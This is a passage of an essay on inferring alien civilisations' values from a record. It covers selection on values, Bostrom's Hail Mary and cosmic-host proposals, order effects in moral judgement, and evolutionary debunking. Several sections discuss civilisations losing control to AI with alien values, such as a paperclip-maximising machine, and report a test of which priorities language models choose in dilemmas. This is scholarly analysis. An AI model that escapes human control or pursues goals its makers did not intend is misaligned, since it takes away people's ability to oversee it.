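An observer who starts with equal confidence in all three models gives them weights of 50%, 17% and 33% after reading the library, and so puts the chance that the civilisation will care about strangers at 45%. Other observers can reach very different answers from the same library.

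| Observer | Confidence in the three models before reading | Answer before reading | Answer after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 33%, 33%, 33% | 35% | 45% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 60%, 30% | 22% | 26% |
| Optimist | 80%, 10%, 10% | 67% | 72% |

The library shifts the pessimist's and the optimist's estimates by about five percentage points each, leaving them 46 points apart. The effect is small because the library ends before the three models' predictions diverge widely. The calculation also leaves out any model that nobody has thought of. The weights on the three models always add up to 100%, so the observer will end up trusting them even if all three are wrong.

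### What a model has to contain

Will Aldred outlined a fuller model in a comment on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay by Buhler. Aldred starts by spreading probability evenly over all possible values, then asks which would survive each stage of a civilisation's history. Natural selection favours values that correlate with fitness. Cultural evolution comes next, and Aldred finds its effects harder to predict. Some civilisations then destroy themselves, which removes values that encourage reckless conflict. Among the survivors, those that want to spread through space end up occupying more of it.

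A model also has to describe the species' ecology and social structure. A species that hunts in packs starts with different attitudes to strangers from one that grazes in herds. Social structure determines whose values count. If a small caste controls the rockets, the model must predict what that caste wants, even if everyone else wants something different.

Powerful AI could undo much of this selection. If a civilisation builds machines that don't share its values and loses control to them, Aldred expects the result to look more like the even spread he started with. If this happened to 40% of civilisations and the machines' values didn't overlap with ours at all, Finnveden's estimate of an 18% average overlap with distant civilisations would fall to about 11%. The size of the effect depends on how hard it is to give machines the intended values, whether machines that fail to get those values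 usually end up with similar ones, and how many civilisations see the danger and decide not to build such machines.

### Convergence and contingency

If separate histories tend to reach the same result, the models won't differ much and choosing the wrong one will do little harm. Stephen Jay Gould thought that separate histories would diverge. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of animal fossils from about 500 million years ago, and playing it again. He believed that different groups would survive, largely through luck, and that nothing like humans would appear.

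Simon Conway Morris, who had described many of the same fossils, disagreed in *Life's Solution* (2003). He argued that only a few solutions work, so separate lineages keep evolving them. For example, octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, and ants and termites separately began to farm fungus. He expected something like human intelligence to evolve on any planet enough like Earth, though he suspected that such planets are very rare.

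A list of convergences can't settle the argument, because it leaves out the lineages that faced the same problem and solved it differently or not at all. The examples also aren't fully independent. Octopus and vertebrate eyes both develop with the help of a gene that their common ancestor already had, and a species from another planet would have inherited nothing from that ancestor.

Richard Lenski's experiment with bacteria comes closer to rerunning evolution from the same starting point. In 1988 he founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor, and his laboratory has regularly frozen samples of them since. All 12 evolved larger cells, grew faster on the sugar in their flasks, and lost the ability to live on another sugar, ribose. But only one population began to feed on citrate, after about 31,500 generations. Citrate had been in every flask from the start, but *E. coli* normally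 can't use it in the presence of oxygen.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then thawed samples from that population's past and let them evolve again. In 2008 they reported that about 17 trillion cells from the ancestor and the first 15,000 generations had produced no citrate-eaters. Bacteria from later generations produced them repeatedly, so an earlier mutation must have made the change easier. In 2016, however, another laboratory obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* in as few as 12 generations by growing the bacteria in conditions that strongly favoured the ability. Strong selection therefore routinely produced a trait that had looked like a historical accident under weak selection.

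If values behave in the same way, those that affect survival in every generation should appear on many planets, and those that rarely affect it should depend on accidents. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum makes a similar distinction in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020). He leaves the chemistry and appearance of aliens open and asks what any evolved animal must be able to do. Competition, predators and changeable surroundings should exist wherever life is complex, so he expects alien animals to move, sense, communicate and often cooperate. How they do these things will depend on conditions such as whether they live in air or water.

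This approach suggests that a species able to build a library values some of its companions, but again does not show how far that concern extends. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* acknowledges that research on how aliens might evolve has not focused on their moral preferences.

The astronomer Charles Lineweaver doubts that evolution tends to converge on human-like intelligence. Octopuses, for example, are clever and dexterous but have not evolved it. His argument matters a great deal for estimating how many civilisations exist, but much less to an observer who has received a package, because its library proves that this species evolved language.

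### How expansion could select for values

An observer who wants to know which aliens control most of the universe needs to consider which ones spread. In an essay from *What values will control the Future?* (2023), Buhler argues that some values encourage expansion more than others and will therefore be more common among the civilisations with the most territory. An agent that values expansion for its own sake will probably settle more planets than one that regards settlement as a kind of pollution.

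Buhler distinguishes selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. He takes his example of the first from a 1998 paper by Robin Hanson about colonists far from home who can claim any unoccupied place they reach. Hanson expects those at the front to "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge", because anyone with other priorities falls behind. In selection between civilisations, the most expansionist species and their descendants take more territory than the rest.

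Buhler thinks selection within a civilisation would be much stronger than selection between civilisations, unless the civilisation fixes its values early. A small advantage can grow very large if it compounds. If two groups of colonists start with the same number of colonies and one founds 1% more per generation than the other, it will have about 21,000 times as many after 1,000 generations. Two civilisations that each expand once and then meet go through fewer rounds of selection.

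He gives two reasons to expect strong selection. Advanced AI could speed up the competition, and agents struggling to keep up in a race for space would not have the unusual freedom that people may have today to believe and value almost anything. Hanson calls this present period of freedom the "Dream Time".

Nearly every goal gives an agent some reason to gather resources, which is a serious difficulty for the thesis. Carl Shulman compares "Locusts", who want only to expand, with "Eudaimonians", who want as many rich, happy lives as possible. The Eudaimonians could settle space first and create the happy lives later, so they might expand almost as fast as the Locusts. Buhler finds this argument far from conclusive, but accepts that the strength of selection depends on which values are competing.

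Simple arithmetic supports Shulman as far as competition between civilisations is concerned. Suppose two civilisations would otherwise expand at the same speed from the same date, but one spends 1,000 years thinking before it sets off. Even if they expand at close to the speed of light, the delay moves the place where they meet by only about 500 light-years. That is a trivial loss for a civilisation that expands across millions of light-years, whereas one that decides to stay at home after 1,000 years of thought loses all the territory it could have settled.

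Buhler later applied his thesis to concern about suffering. Agents who care only about creating pleasure can start expanding at once, but agents who also care about preventing suffering have to ask whether their colonies would contain it, and some might conclude that they shouldn't expand. Selection against concern for suffering is therefore more plausible than selection against a wish for happy lives.

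One commenter thought selection within civilisations would be fairly weak and selection between them extremely weak, because strong selection needs many different agents competing for a long time. To the commenter, the people now trying to control advanced AI seemed only somewhat more expansionist than average. Buhler replied that the real competition hasn't begun, because nobody is colonising space. Buhler argued that if future AI leaves its makers' values open to change, cautious expansionists will either lose the race to reckless ones or join them and be pushed out for slowing things down.

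Another commenter pointed out that the result may depend on physics. If a mildly expansionist civilisation can travel at nearly the speed of light, an extremely expansionist one can't go much faster. A third compared full technological development to a mountain summit. If there are many routes up, a civilisation that refuses to create suffering minds can choose one that doesn't require them, but if the only route requires them, it will fall behind civilisations that are willing to create them.

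Buhler calls the basic thesis trivially true and says he is very uncertain how much it matters. That seems right. Even if the effect is large, it applies to the civilisations that take the most territory, and the species described in the package may never have left its planet.

### A series of races

Maxime Riché, who studies how alien civilisations should affect priorities on Earth, argued in 2025 that selection starts long before anyone reaches space. He estimates that if humanity never expanded, other civilisations would take at least 84% of the resources it would have used, so he asks whether they would use them very differently than humanity would. His argument concerns the individuals who most influence what their civilisation becomes. On Earth, he suggests, these might be the ten people with the most influence over AI, or the top 10,000 if its development is less centralised.

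Riché describes these individuals as the winners of a series of races in which early leaders tend to shut out the rest. The first race is between kinds of biochemistry, followed by races between planets, species, regions, states, companies and finally individuals. He expects the winning species to live on land, learn well from one another and have large brains for their size. He expects the winning states to value science and economic freedom, and the winning individuals to be capable, ambitious and often from privileged backgrounds.

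Riché's case is strongest for biochemistry. Estimates of how often life leads to a spacefaring civilisation are uncertain by 40 or more powers of ten. Suppose the rates for two kinds of biochemistry fall independently within a range of 40 powers of ten, with each power equally likely. There is then about a 95% chance that one rate is more than ten times the other. Riché thinks the kind that produces more civilisations is probably life based on carbon and water.

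Riché also expects some values to converge because every society faces similar problems. Large projects attract free riders, so societies need norms that reward people who contribute and punish people who don't. Anyone who delegates a task risks being cheated, which favours accountability and trust. Cooperation can also evolve through well-understood mechanisms such as help between relatives, repeated exchanges and the wish for a good reputation. Bottlenecks such as nuclear war and environmental collapse remove civilisations that are bad at cooperating, although he thinks these have much weaker effects than the races.

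For most of the races, the predicted winner resembles whoever won on Earth. That could be because Riché has found general laws, or because he knew the result in advance. His account of why science and economic freedom lead to power is plausible, but a writer using the same method in the year 1000 would have looked at China or the Islamic world and might have credited different institutions. Riché acknowledges that he doesn't review the arguments against his claim.

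The races narrow down abilities more than values. An ambitious founder of a technology company could want to fill the galaxy with happy people, monuments or copies of himself. Riché argues that the far future is so hard to predict that people have little reason to expect human and alien civilisations to produce different amounts of value on average. This is more cautious than claiming that aliens share human values. It may be true, but it doesn't help an observer identify anyone's values, because two civilisations can be expected to produce the same amount of value even if they want different things.

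### One observed civilisation

All these models draw on the history of a single planet. Suppose three observers estimate the probability that the next civilisation will care about strangers, and their only evidence is that humans do, at least a little. All three begin at 50%. The first treats every possible share of caring civilisations as equally likely, and moves to 67%. The second was already fairly sure that the share is close to half, and moves to about 52%. The third thinks that either nearly all civilisations care or nearly none do, and moves to nearly 100%.

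Astronomers have the same difficulty with the origin of life. Life appeared within a few hundred million years after Earth became cool enough for it, which many people took as evidence that life starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how much this evidence should count and found that the answer depended mostly on the choice of prior. Finding one other independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence.

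Humans are also not a random sample of intelligent species. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) explains that if intelligence takes a very long time to evolve, it can appear only on planets where life began early. Anyone who wonders about the origin of life would therefore find that it began early on their own planet, even if life rarely begins early. The same reasoning applies to some values. Only a species with curious members will ask what aliens want, so human curiosity is poor evidence that intelligent species are usually curious.

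Choosing a neutral prior may not avoid the problem, because a prior that is neutral about one quantity can be strongly biased about another. Suppose a planet tests positive for life either because it has life or because something lifeless produces the same signal. An astronomer who treats every possible rate of each as equally likely will expect three quarters of planets to test positive, before looking at any. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) finds that two standard priors of this sort are strongly biased towards large numbers of positive results. It proposes a different prior, designed to make every number of positive results equally likely.

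A model's conclusions can also depend on whether its unknown quantities rise and fall together. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) examines the idea that finding alien life would be bad news, since it would suggest that the main obstacle to spreading through space still lies ahead of us. Two priors that treated the unknown probabilities as independent supported this idea, but a third that linked them contradicted it. The paper warns that there is no independent evidence for the priors and too little data to outweigh them. Models of civilisations have the same weakness. For example, if whatever makes a species share its food also makes it careful with AI, a species that shares food is more likely to be careful with AI than it would be if the two traits were unrelated.

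Human history offers some evidence that separate civilisations develop similar institutions. People in the Americas and Eurasia had almost no contact for over 10,000 years, yet when Spaniards reached Mexico in 1519 they found cities, markets, taxes, priests, slaves and an emperor. But the Aztecs and the Spaniards had nearly the same genes, so the comparison doesn't show what a species with a different nature would have built.

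### Simulating other histories

A powerful enough observer could create more examples. In the talk *Why Now?* (2012), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, imagines superintelligences that want to communicate but are too far apart for any signal to travel between them. Each could instead simulate the other. If the simulations were accurate, interacting with them would be like talking to the originals.

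To find out which minds to simulate, Tallinn's superintelligence searches through possible histories. It runs one history forward until a superintelligence appears, then goes back a short way, changes something and runs it forward again. Next time it goes back further. It simulates a shared past only once. For example, simulating ten civilisations that share four billion years of history and differ only in the last 10,000 would take four billion years of simulated time plus 100,000, compared with 40 billion if each started from the beginning.

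An observer with the package could use a similar search. They would discard every simulated history that didn't produce a genome, fossils and library like those in the package, and see what the remaining civilisations went on to do. Counts of these outcomes would replace some of the guesses in the sum over models. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, expects the most advanced civilisations to be able to run vast numbers of simulations of human-like histories.

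Bostrom's estimates from 2003 suggest how much computation this would take. He assumed that 100 billion people had lived for an average of 50 years, and that a brain performs between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. This gives roughly 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>37</sup> operations for all human thought so far. He also estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, enough to perform them all in far less than a thousandth of a second.

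Simulating evolution would take much more computation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would require a computer that performs between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. At the upper figure, the planet-sized computer would need a century to simulate one history. These estimates cover only nervous systems, not bodies, weather or anything else that affects which animals survive.

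The number of possible histories is a bigger obstacle. A history with only 100 two-way branching points has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible versions. The observer would have to sample them, and almost none of the samples would produce the same library. The observer would also still need a prior over starting planets. If simulated creatures can feel, simulating their famines and wars would cause real suffering.

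One commenter on Tallinn's talk doubted that superintelligences would spend much effort on the period before superintelligence, since they would presumably be more interested in one another. Another replied that anyone who wants to understand the superintelligences they might meet needs to know where those came from.

### Following the lead of alien machines

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) suggests a practical use for rough guesses about distant civilisations. Programmers who are about to build a superintelligent machine but haven't worked out how to give it good values could give it the goal of following the lead of superintelligences elsewhere, in the hope that some of them have values close to ours. Bostrom offers the idea only as a fallback.

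In his first version, the machine would copy whatever physical structures it believed alien superintelligences would build. This requires a definition of a good copy. To people, a large human resembles a small human much more than it resembles a cylinder of its own size and mass, but a crude physical measure might rate the cylinder as the closer match. In the second version, the machine would work out, without sending any message, what alien superintelligences would tell it to do if a message describing its situation appeared in front of them.

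The second version needs an *agent detector*, a procedure for finding superintelligent agents within the machine's model of the universe. That model might describe a distant galaxy in terms of particles and energy, without identifying which parts are agents. The programmers would have to write code in advance that solves much the same problem Lewis posed about Karl.

The programmers would also need filters to choose which agents to follow. One filter would count only superintelligences that arose independently, because otherwise an alien machine could gain influence by copying itself. Others would select for friendliness. The programmers couldn't filter for human-friendly values directly, because if they could define those values they wouldn't need the proposal. They would have to use a simpler trait that correlates with friendliness, such as whether a machine began as a copy of a biological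 brain, or how long its makers took to build it after some earlier milestone. To choose such a trait, they would need a civilisation model that predicts a machine's values from its origins.

Bostrom's third version is a trade. The programmers make their machine want every independent superintelligence to produce a "cookie", a small object such as a particular one-megabyte file. Alien machines could make cookies at almost no cost, and in return this machine would give them some influence over what it does. Bostrom calls such a value *porous*, because it covers a large region and leaves plenty of room there for other values. When the machine's main goal *U*<sub>1</sub> has a positive value, its overall goal is

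*U* = *U*<sub>1</sub>(1 + *γU*<sub>2</sub>) + *εU*<sub>2</sub>

where *U*<sub>2</sub> is the share of alien superintelligences that make a cookie, *γ* sets how much cookies matter, and *ε* is a tiny number that keeps the machine interested in cookies even if *U*<sub>1</sub> is zero.

Suppose the programmers fail and the machine's main goal is to turn 100 billion galaxies into paperclips. If *γ* is 0.1, persuading another 1% of alien superintelligences to make cookies raises *U* by 0.1%, so the machine would give up to 100 million galaxies to do it. Bostrom puts the figure at a billion, but his formula gives a tenth of that. He then assumes that alien machines capture 1% of the gain, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions. Under these assumptions, about 100 galaxies would be left for human purposes.

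The calculation shows that the proposal needs little accuracy. The programmers only have to know that a small fraction of civilisations care about people like us, not what any particular civilisation wants. But the trade also requires alien machines to guess which file the programmers' machine wants, and to expect it to keep its side of a bargain that nobody has communicated.

Bostrom explains why the human genome would fail as a cookie meant to be found only by machines from human-like civilisations. In a small universe, nobody else has our DNA. A universe large enough to contain other species with our DNA would also contain machines seeking cookies based on almost every other possible genome. An alien machine could then make a cookie from nearly any genome and find a trading partner, so the human genome would no longer single out civilisations like ours.

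### The cosmic host

Ten years later, Bostrom made more ambitious use of guesses about distant civilisations. He describes a "cosmic host", made up of whichever entities have preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale. They could be civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligences, gods, or whoever is running our universe if it is a simulation. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. If its members share norms, he argues, people have moral and prudential reasons to respect those norms and to build superintelligence that respects them too. He compares this to a traveller in a sleeping compartment, who has reason to leave the window open if everyone else has asked for it.

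This depends on the host's members having something in common. Bostrom suggests that advanced societies might converge because they all have AI advisers and can redesign themselves. He also allows that almost all civilisations that lose control of their AI might end up with machines that went wrong in the same direction. If so, machine takeovers would make values across the universe easier to predict, contrary to Aldred's expectation. But Bostrom says only that current knowledge doesn't rule this out. Members could also agree on norms without wanting the same things, as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator.

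An essay from March 2026 sets out the chain of assumptions behind the argument. Besides the existence of advanced civilisations, it requires that:

- they are rational in some sense that we can reason about;
- at least some of them can coordinate on a large scale;
- they have stable preferences about the universe as a whole;
- some of those preferences are morally binding on us or prudent for us to follow;
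- a superintelligence could discover what those preferences are.

Each assumption depends on the earlier ones. Even if each had an 80% chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33%.

The essay raises doubts about several of them. Behaviour that suits an animal's environment needn't resemble human reasoning, so a successful alien species might not deliberate about norms at all. Some advanced civilisations might hide from dangerous neighbours, lose interest in the outside world, or sleep for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for them to compute more efficiently. Light takes so long to travel between civilisations that they might never be able to enforce an agreement. And if one civilisation is much stronger than the rest, its rules are just commands, which others may have prudent reasons to obey but less moral reason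 to respect.

The essay nevertheless suggests some norms that cooperative civilisations might share: holding accurate beliefs, caring about everyone who can be harmed, giving priority to preventing extreme suffering, cooperating with similar agents, and being cautious about irreversible changes. Accurate beliefs are a good candidate because they make almost any goal easier to achieve. Giving priority to preventing suffering is much more doubtful, because Buhler's argument about expansion implies that the civilisations with the most territory may care least about suffering.

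The essay also reports a test of whether language models would accept the idea of a cosmic host. In 30 moral dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories, the models had to choose between helping humans, reducing suffering and following the host's presumed preferences. Without further instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 mostly chose to help humans and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 mostly chose to reduce suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's preferences 18% of the time. That rose to 35% when it was given a set of principles that treated the host as 90% likely to exist, but the same principles raised Claude Opus 4.6's figure by only three percentage points.

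In a separate exercise, two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated Bostrom's paper, with one more sympathetic to it. The sympathetic copy had largely conceded by the 24th turn. Even when models discussed the universe as a whole, they tended to return to human interests and institutions.

The author ran most of the dilemmas, which language models had written, only three times per model. The results can't show what aliens want, because the models learned from human writing and were then trained to behave in ways that people approve of. But the results give an observer a reason not to rely on such a model to choose priors about alien values, since it would probably favour the civilisations most like our own.

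## Whether a record can predict values after reflection

A species that can reach other stars has probably had thousands of years to think about what it wants. It may have given up values that are common in its early books and adopted others that no writer in the record had heard of. An observer who worked out only what its members wanted at the time the record ends could be wrong about what the civilisation will do with its power.

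Someone who wants to help the species has another reason to look beyond its present wants. In Oesterheld's example, a thirsty woman has a *stated preference* to drink from a glass that she doesn't know is poisoned, but her *idealised preference* is not to drink from it. Most people would want the man holding the glass to refuse her.

These two reasons don't always lead to the same values. If a civilisation never reflects carefully, its idealised values won't affect what it does. A helper might still want to serve those values, but someone who only wants to predict the civilisation's behaviour could ignore them.

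### Mistakes about facts and changes of heart

The poisoned glass is an easy case because the woman's values never change. She wanted to live all along and was wrong about how to do it. An observer can often correct this kind of mistake from the record. For example, the library might contain praise for lead pipes, while the bones in the package show that lead was slowly killing the people who drank from the pipes. The species would almost certainly replace the pipes if it knew.

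Oesterheld's example of eating meat is harder. Most people find it acceptable, but some might change their view if they knew more about animal minds or conditions in factory farms. Others might do so only after hearing a moral argument that contains no new facts. An observer has to know which arguments the agent would find persuasive to predict this second kind of change.

Writing about idealised values in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave several examples of people whose attitudes might change on reflection. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but it is really a robot that feels nothing. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would lose interest if she realised she was trying to impress a friend. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but acceptable to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child. He also thinks there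 is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Only Alfred's mistake is purely factual. Betty has to decide whether her motive discredits the cause. Giovanni has to give up one of his three beliefs, and he can't determine which by learning more about suits or children.

### The order of arguments

If Giovanni's choice depends on which case he hears first, an observer would need to know the order as well as the arguments to predict it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, 2012) tested whether professional philosophers avoid this influence. They gave moral dilemmas in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities.

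Two of the dilemmas involve a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can stop it by pushing a heavy man into its path. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. People who saw Push first usually condemned it and then judged Switch equally harshly. People who saw Switch first often approved of it, but still condemned Push.

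The table shows how many people gave both actions the same rating.

| Participants | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and expertise in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the researchers also varied the order of a pair of cases about moral luck, the gap widened, with rates of 70% and 28%. Among ethics PhDs,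 the rates were 62% and 29%.

This suggests that some philosophers chose a principle to fit judgements that the order had already influenced. But the effect on principles may not be reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports almost no difference in a larger experiment with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. Among philosophers who saw Switch first, 59% accepted the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw it second.

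The order of the cases again influenced judgements about them. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order influenced them just as much. It also influenced philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. Philosophers' choices between two disaster plans also depended on the wording. When the descriptions gave the number of people who would die, 79% chose the riskier plan, but only 32% did when the descriptions gave the number who would be saved.

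Idealisation means much more than a minute or two of thought. A civilisation could go over the same cases for centuries, in every possible order, which might remove the order effect. But Oesterheld worries that agents may lock into a position and resist later arguments, in which case more time wouldn't help.

A standard model from probability theory shows how an agent could reach a stable view that nobody could have predicted. An urn contains one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The colours stand for the two sides of a moral question, and each draw stands for accepting an argument, which makes other arguments on that side more persuasive. The share of white balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%.

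If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, each colour's final share will be between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. Likewise, early arguments matter much less to an agent who already has many commitments. An observer could therefore better predict the species' views on questions it has argued over for centuries than on questions it has only begun to ask, such as what should happen in other galaxies.

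### Reflection that doesn't change behaviour

People can also change their moral opinions without changing what they do. In a survey reported in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013), 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other departments. The researchers later asked the same people whether they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, and 37% of ethicists, 33% of other philosophers and 45% of other professors said they had.

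Ethicists were also about as likely as their colleagues to answer students' emails and pay conference fees. One possible exception was that audiences at environmental ethics sessions left less rubbish behind than other conference audiences (3% against 12%). Reflection may therefore affect behaviour mainly on the narrow subjects that people spend their careers studying.

If a value is something an agent acts on, many of these ethicists hadn't acquired a new value. An observer could have predicted what they ate better from their past food purchases than from their articles. But the ethicists couldn't stop liking meat just by deciding that they should, whereas a species that can redesign its own desires could make its behaviour match its conclusions. Reflection might therefore change such a species much more than it changes us.

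### Which changes of mind an agent would accept

An agent's idealised values depend on which changes of mind count as improvements. Oesterheld imagines a scripture that brainwashes its readers, and nobody would want a distant helper to serve the values they would have after reading it. He concludes that agents have preferences about how others should idealise them, and that a helper should follow those preferences. He admits that this solves the problem only in theory, because it seems very difficult to find out what distant agents would approve of.

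Carlsmith's examples show that people could disagree even about ordinary reading. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She could regard the novel as brainwashing, or as a view of life she is missing. If she reads it, she will think it showed her the truth, which is what worries her.

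One possible reason to distrust an influence is that it would have worked whatever its content, as with a pattern of lights that could convince people of anything. Carlsmith points out that this reason would also count against loving one's home town, since most people would have become attached to a different town if they had grown up there.

Some agents may not want to reflect much. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that people with firm convictions have something to lose by deferring to a process they don't understand, while people who are unsure mostly stand to gain. A devout species might therefore refuse to consider arguments that a sceptical one would welcome.

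Cultural records could provide some evidence about which ways of changing someone's mind a species considered legitimate. An observer could look at which books were banned, the age at which members could take binding vows, and how the species treated converts and those who left their religion. If courts cancelled promises made while drunk but enforced those made after a moving sermon, the species probably considered sermons a legitimate way to change someone's mind. But the records would contain no rulings on methods of persuasion that had not yet been invented.

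### Idealising others towards oneself

Observers are also likely to imagine that others would come to agree with them. Oesterheld admits he is tempted to do this, as he suspects that many environmentalists would support intervening in nature if they thought more about evolution and how much wild animals suffer. But an environmentalist could equally say that Oesterheld would want to leave nature alone if he appreciated its beauty more. He wouldn't accept that as a fair idealisation of his values, so he is wary of doing the same to others.

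In his more extreme example, a mother reasons that everyone's idealised values would put her son ahead of all other children, because anyone who spent as much time with him as she has would love him most. Any other parent could use the same reasoning to put their own child first.

Part of the problem is that observers know the arguments for their own views best. If they knew equally convincing arguments for other views, they might already have changed their minds. ECL adds a temptation, because observers who think distant agents would come to share their own goals can pursue those goals and call it cooperation. Oesterheld calls this "superrationalizing".

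The principle of charity makes it even harder to predict an agent's values after reflection. An observer who follows it fills gaps in the evidence with their own values, and may then assume that reflection would remove the remaining differences. Darwin imagined people who live like hive bees and think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A human observer may feel sure that these people would eventually repent. One of them, reading about us, might feel just as sure that we would eventually think it irresponsible to let idle brothers eat the winter stores.

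### Whether there is a single answer

Carlsmith doubts that an agent's idealised values always exist. He considers the view that something is valuable for an agent because the agent would favour it after a suitable process of idealisation. This view is easy to apply to a machine whose goal is written in one part of its program, since we can improve the machine's knowledge without changing the goal. But a person has no such part, only desires, habits and intuitions that are mixed together. And if a person's values are defined as whatever the process produces, we can't check whether the process has preserved them.

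Someone therefore has to choose the process. Even giving the person full information, which seems an obvious and neutral choice, would mean changing their brain, because no human brain could hold it all. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He can't explain why to Carlsmith, but says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone mad. Full information might also leave conflicts like Giovanni's unresolved, or give different results depending on the order in which he learned things.

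A person could instead choose the process by their present standards. But people's standards conflict too, and this would prevent reflection from correcting their present opinions about how to reflect. Using the standards they would have after idealisation is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. This test also rules out very little, since a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might approve of the brainwashing.

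One reader suggested moving in small steps, with each version of a person approving the next. This avoids the sudden leap to galaxy Joe, but the approved steps can still add up to a large change. If each step replaced a random 1% of a species' values, about 37% of the original values would remain after 100 steps.

Carlsmith allows that different processes of reflection might lead to similar results. Even if they don't, he thinks nearly all of them may share some conclusions. For instance, hardly any plausible future version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks. Where the results differ, he thinks people have to decide whom to become, and that no hypothetical version of themselves can decide for them.

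If he is right, some questions about a species' idealised values have no answer, even with better genome data and more cultural records. But it can still be possible to predict what the species will actually do. It will adopt some way of reflecting, perhaps because a particular school of philosophers won an argument or a war, and it will end up with some set of values. An observer who only wants to predict its behaviour needs to know which way of reflecting it will adopt, whether or not that way is ideal.

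### Learning where a value came from

The package contains information that the species could also discover for itself, including how its values evolved. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) use a thought experiment to explain why such a discovery might matter. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

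*Evolutionary debunking arguments* rest on the premise that natural selection shaped some of our values without regard to whether they were correct. Some of these arguments are aimed at particular values, such as the desire for revenge or a preference for one's own species, and others at all of morality.

The best-known general version is Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Moral *realists*, in her sense, believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. Street asks how selection was related to these truths. If it was unrelated, our values could be close to correct only by a remarkable coincidence. If selection favoured ancestors who recognised the truths, realists have to show that this explains our values better than a simpler account. On the simpler account, ancestors who felt they should care for their children left more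 descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. Street thinks the simpler account is clearly better. She concludes that moral truths depend on the attitudes of the people making the judgements, a view called *constructivism*.

Dale and Saad focus mainly on AI systems that might change their values after meeting such arguments, but any reflective agent could do the same. One of their examples is a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up the belief after reflecting on its evolutionary origins. Suppose the food-storing species believes this too, and its ancestors survived frequent famines. An observer could have predicted the belief from the famines. But if members of the species learn about the famines, they may decide they hold the belief only because it kept their ancestors alive, and give it up.

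Suppose there is a 90% chance that the species will learn where a value came from and, if it does, a 30% chance that it will reject the value. The value then has a 73% chance of surviving. If the species has ten such values and their fates are independent, the chance that all ten survive is about 4%. An observer who predicts that all ten will survive should expect to be wrong about at least one, even while being fairly confident about each.

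These arguments threaten some values much more than others. Many biologists can explain why parents evolved to love their children and still love their own, because that love doesn't depend on believing that the universe requires it. A species that thinks its duties are objective truths has more reason to worry about their origins than one that regards them as its own commitments. An observer would therefore need to find out what the species thinks values are, which its philosophers and theologians probably discussed at length.

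Knowing the origin of a value also doesn't show how far to take the argument that its origin is a reason to reject it. Dale and Saad note that an agent might give up its preference for its own species because the preference came from tribal instincts, then reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. If the library covers a century or two after the species discovered natural selection, the observer could see which values had survived so far.

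### If reflection leads to moral truth

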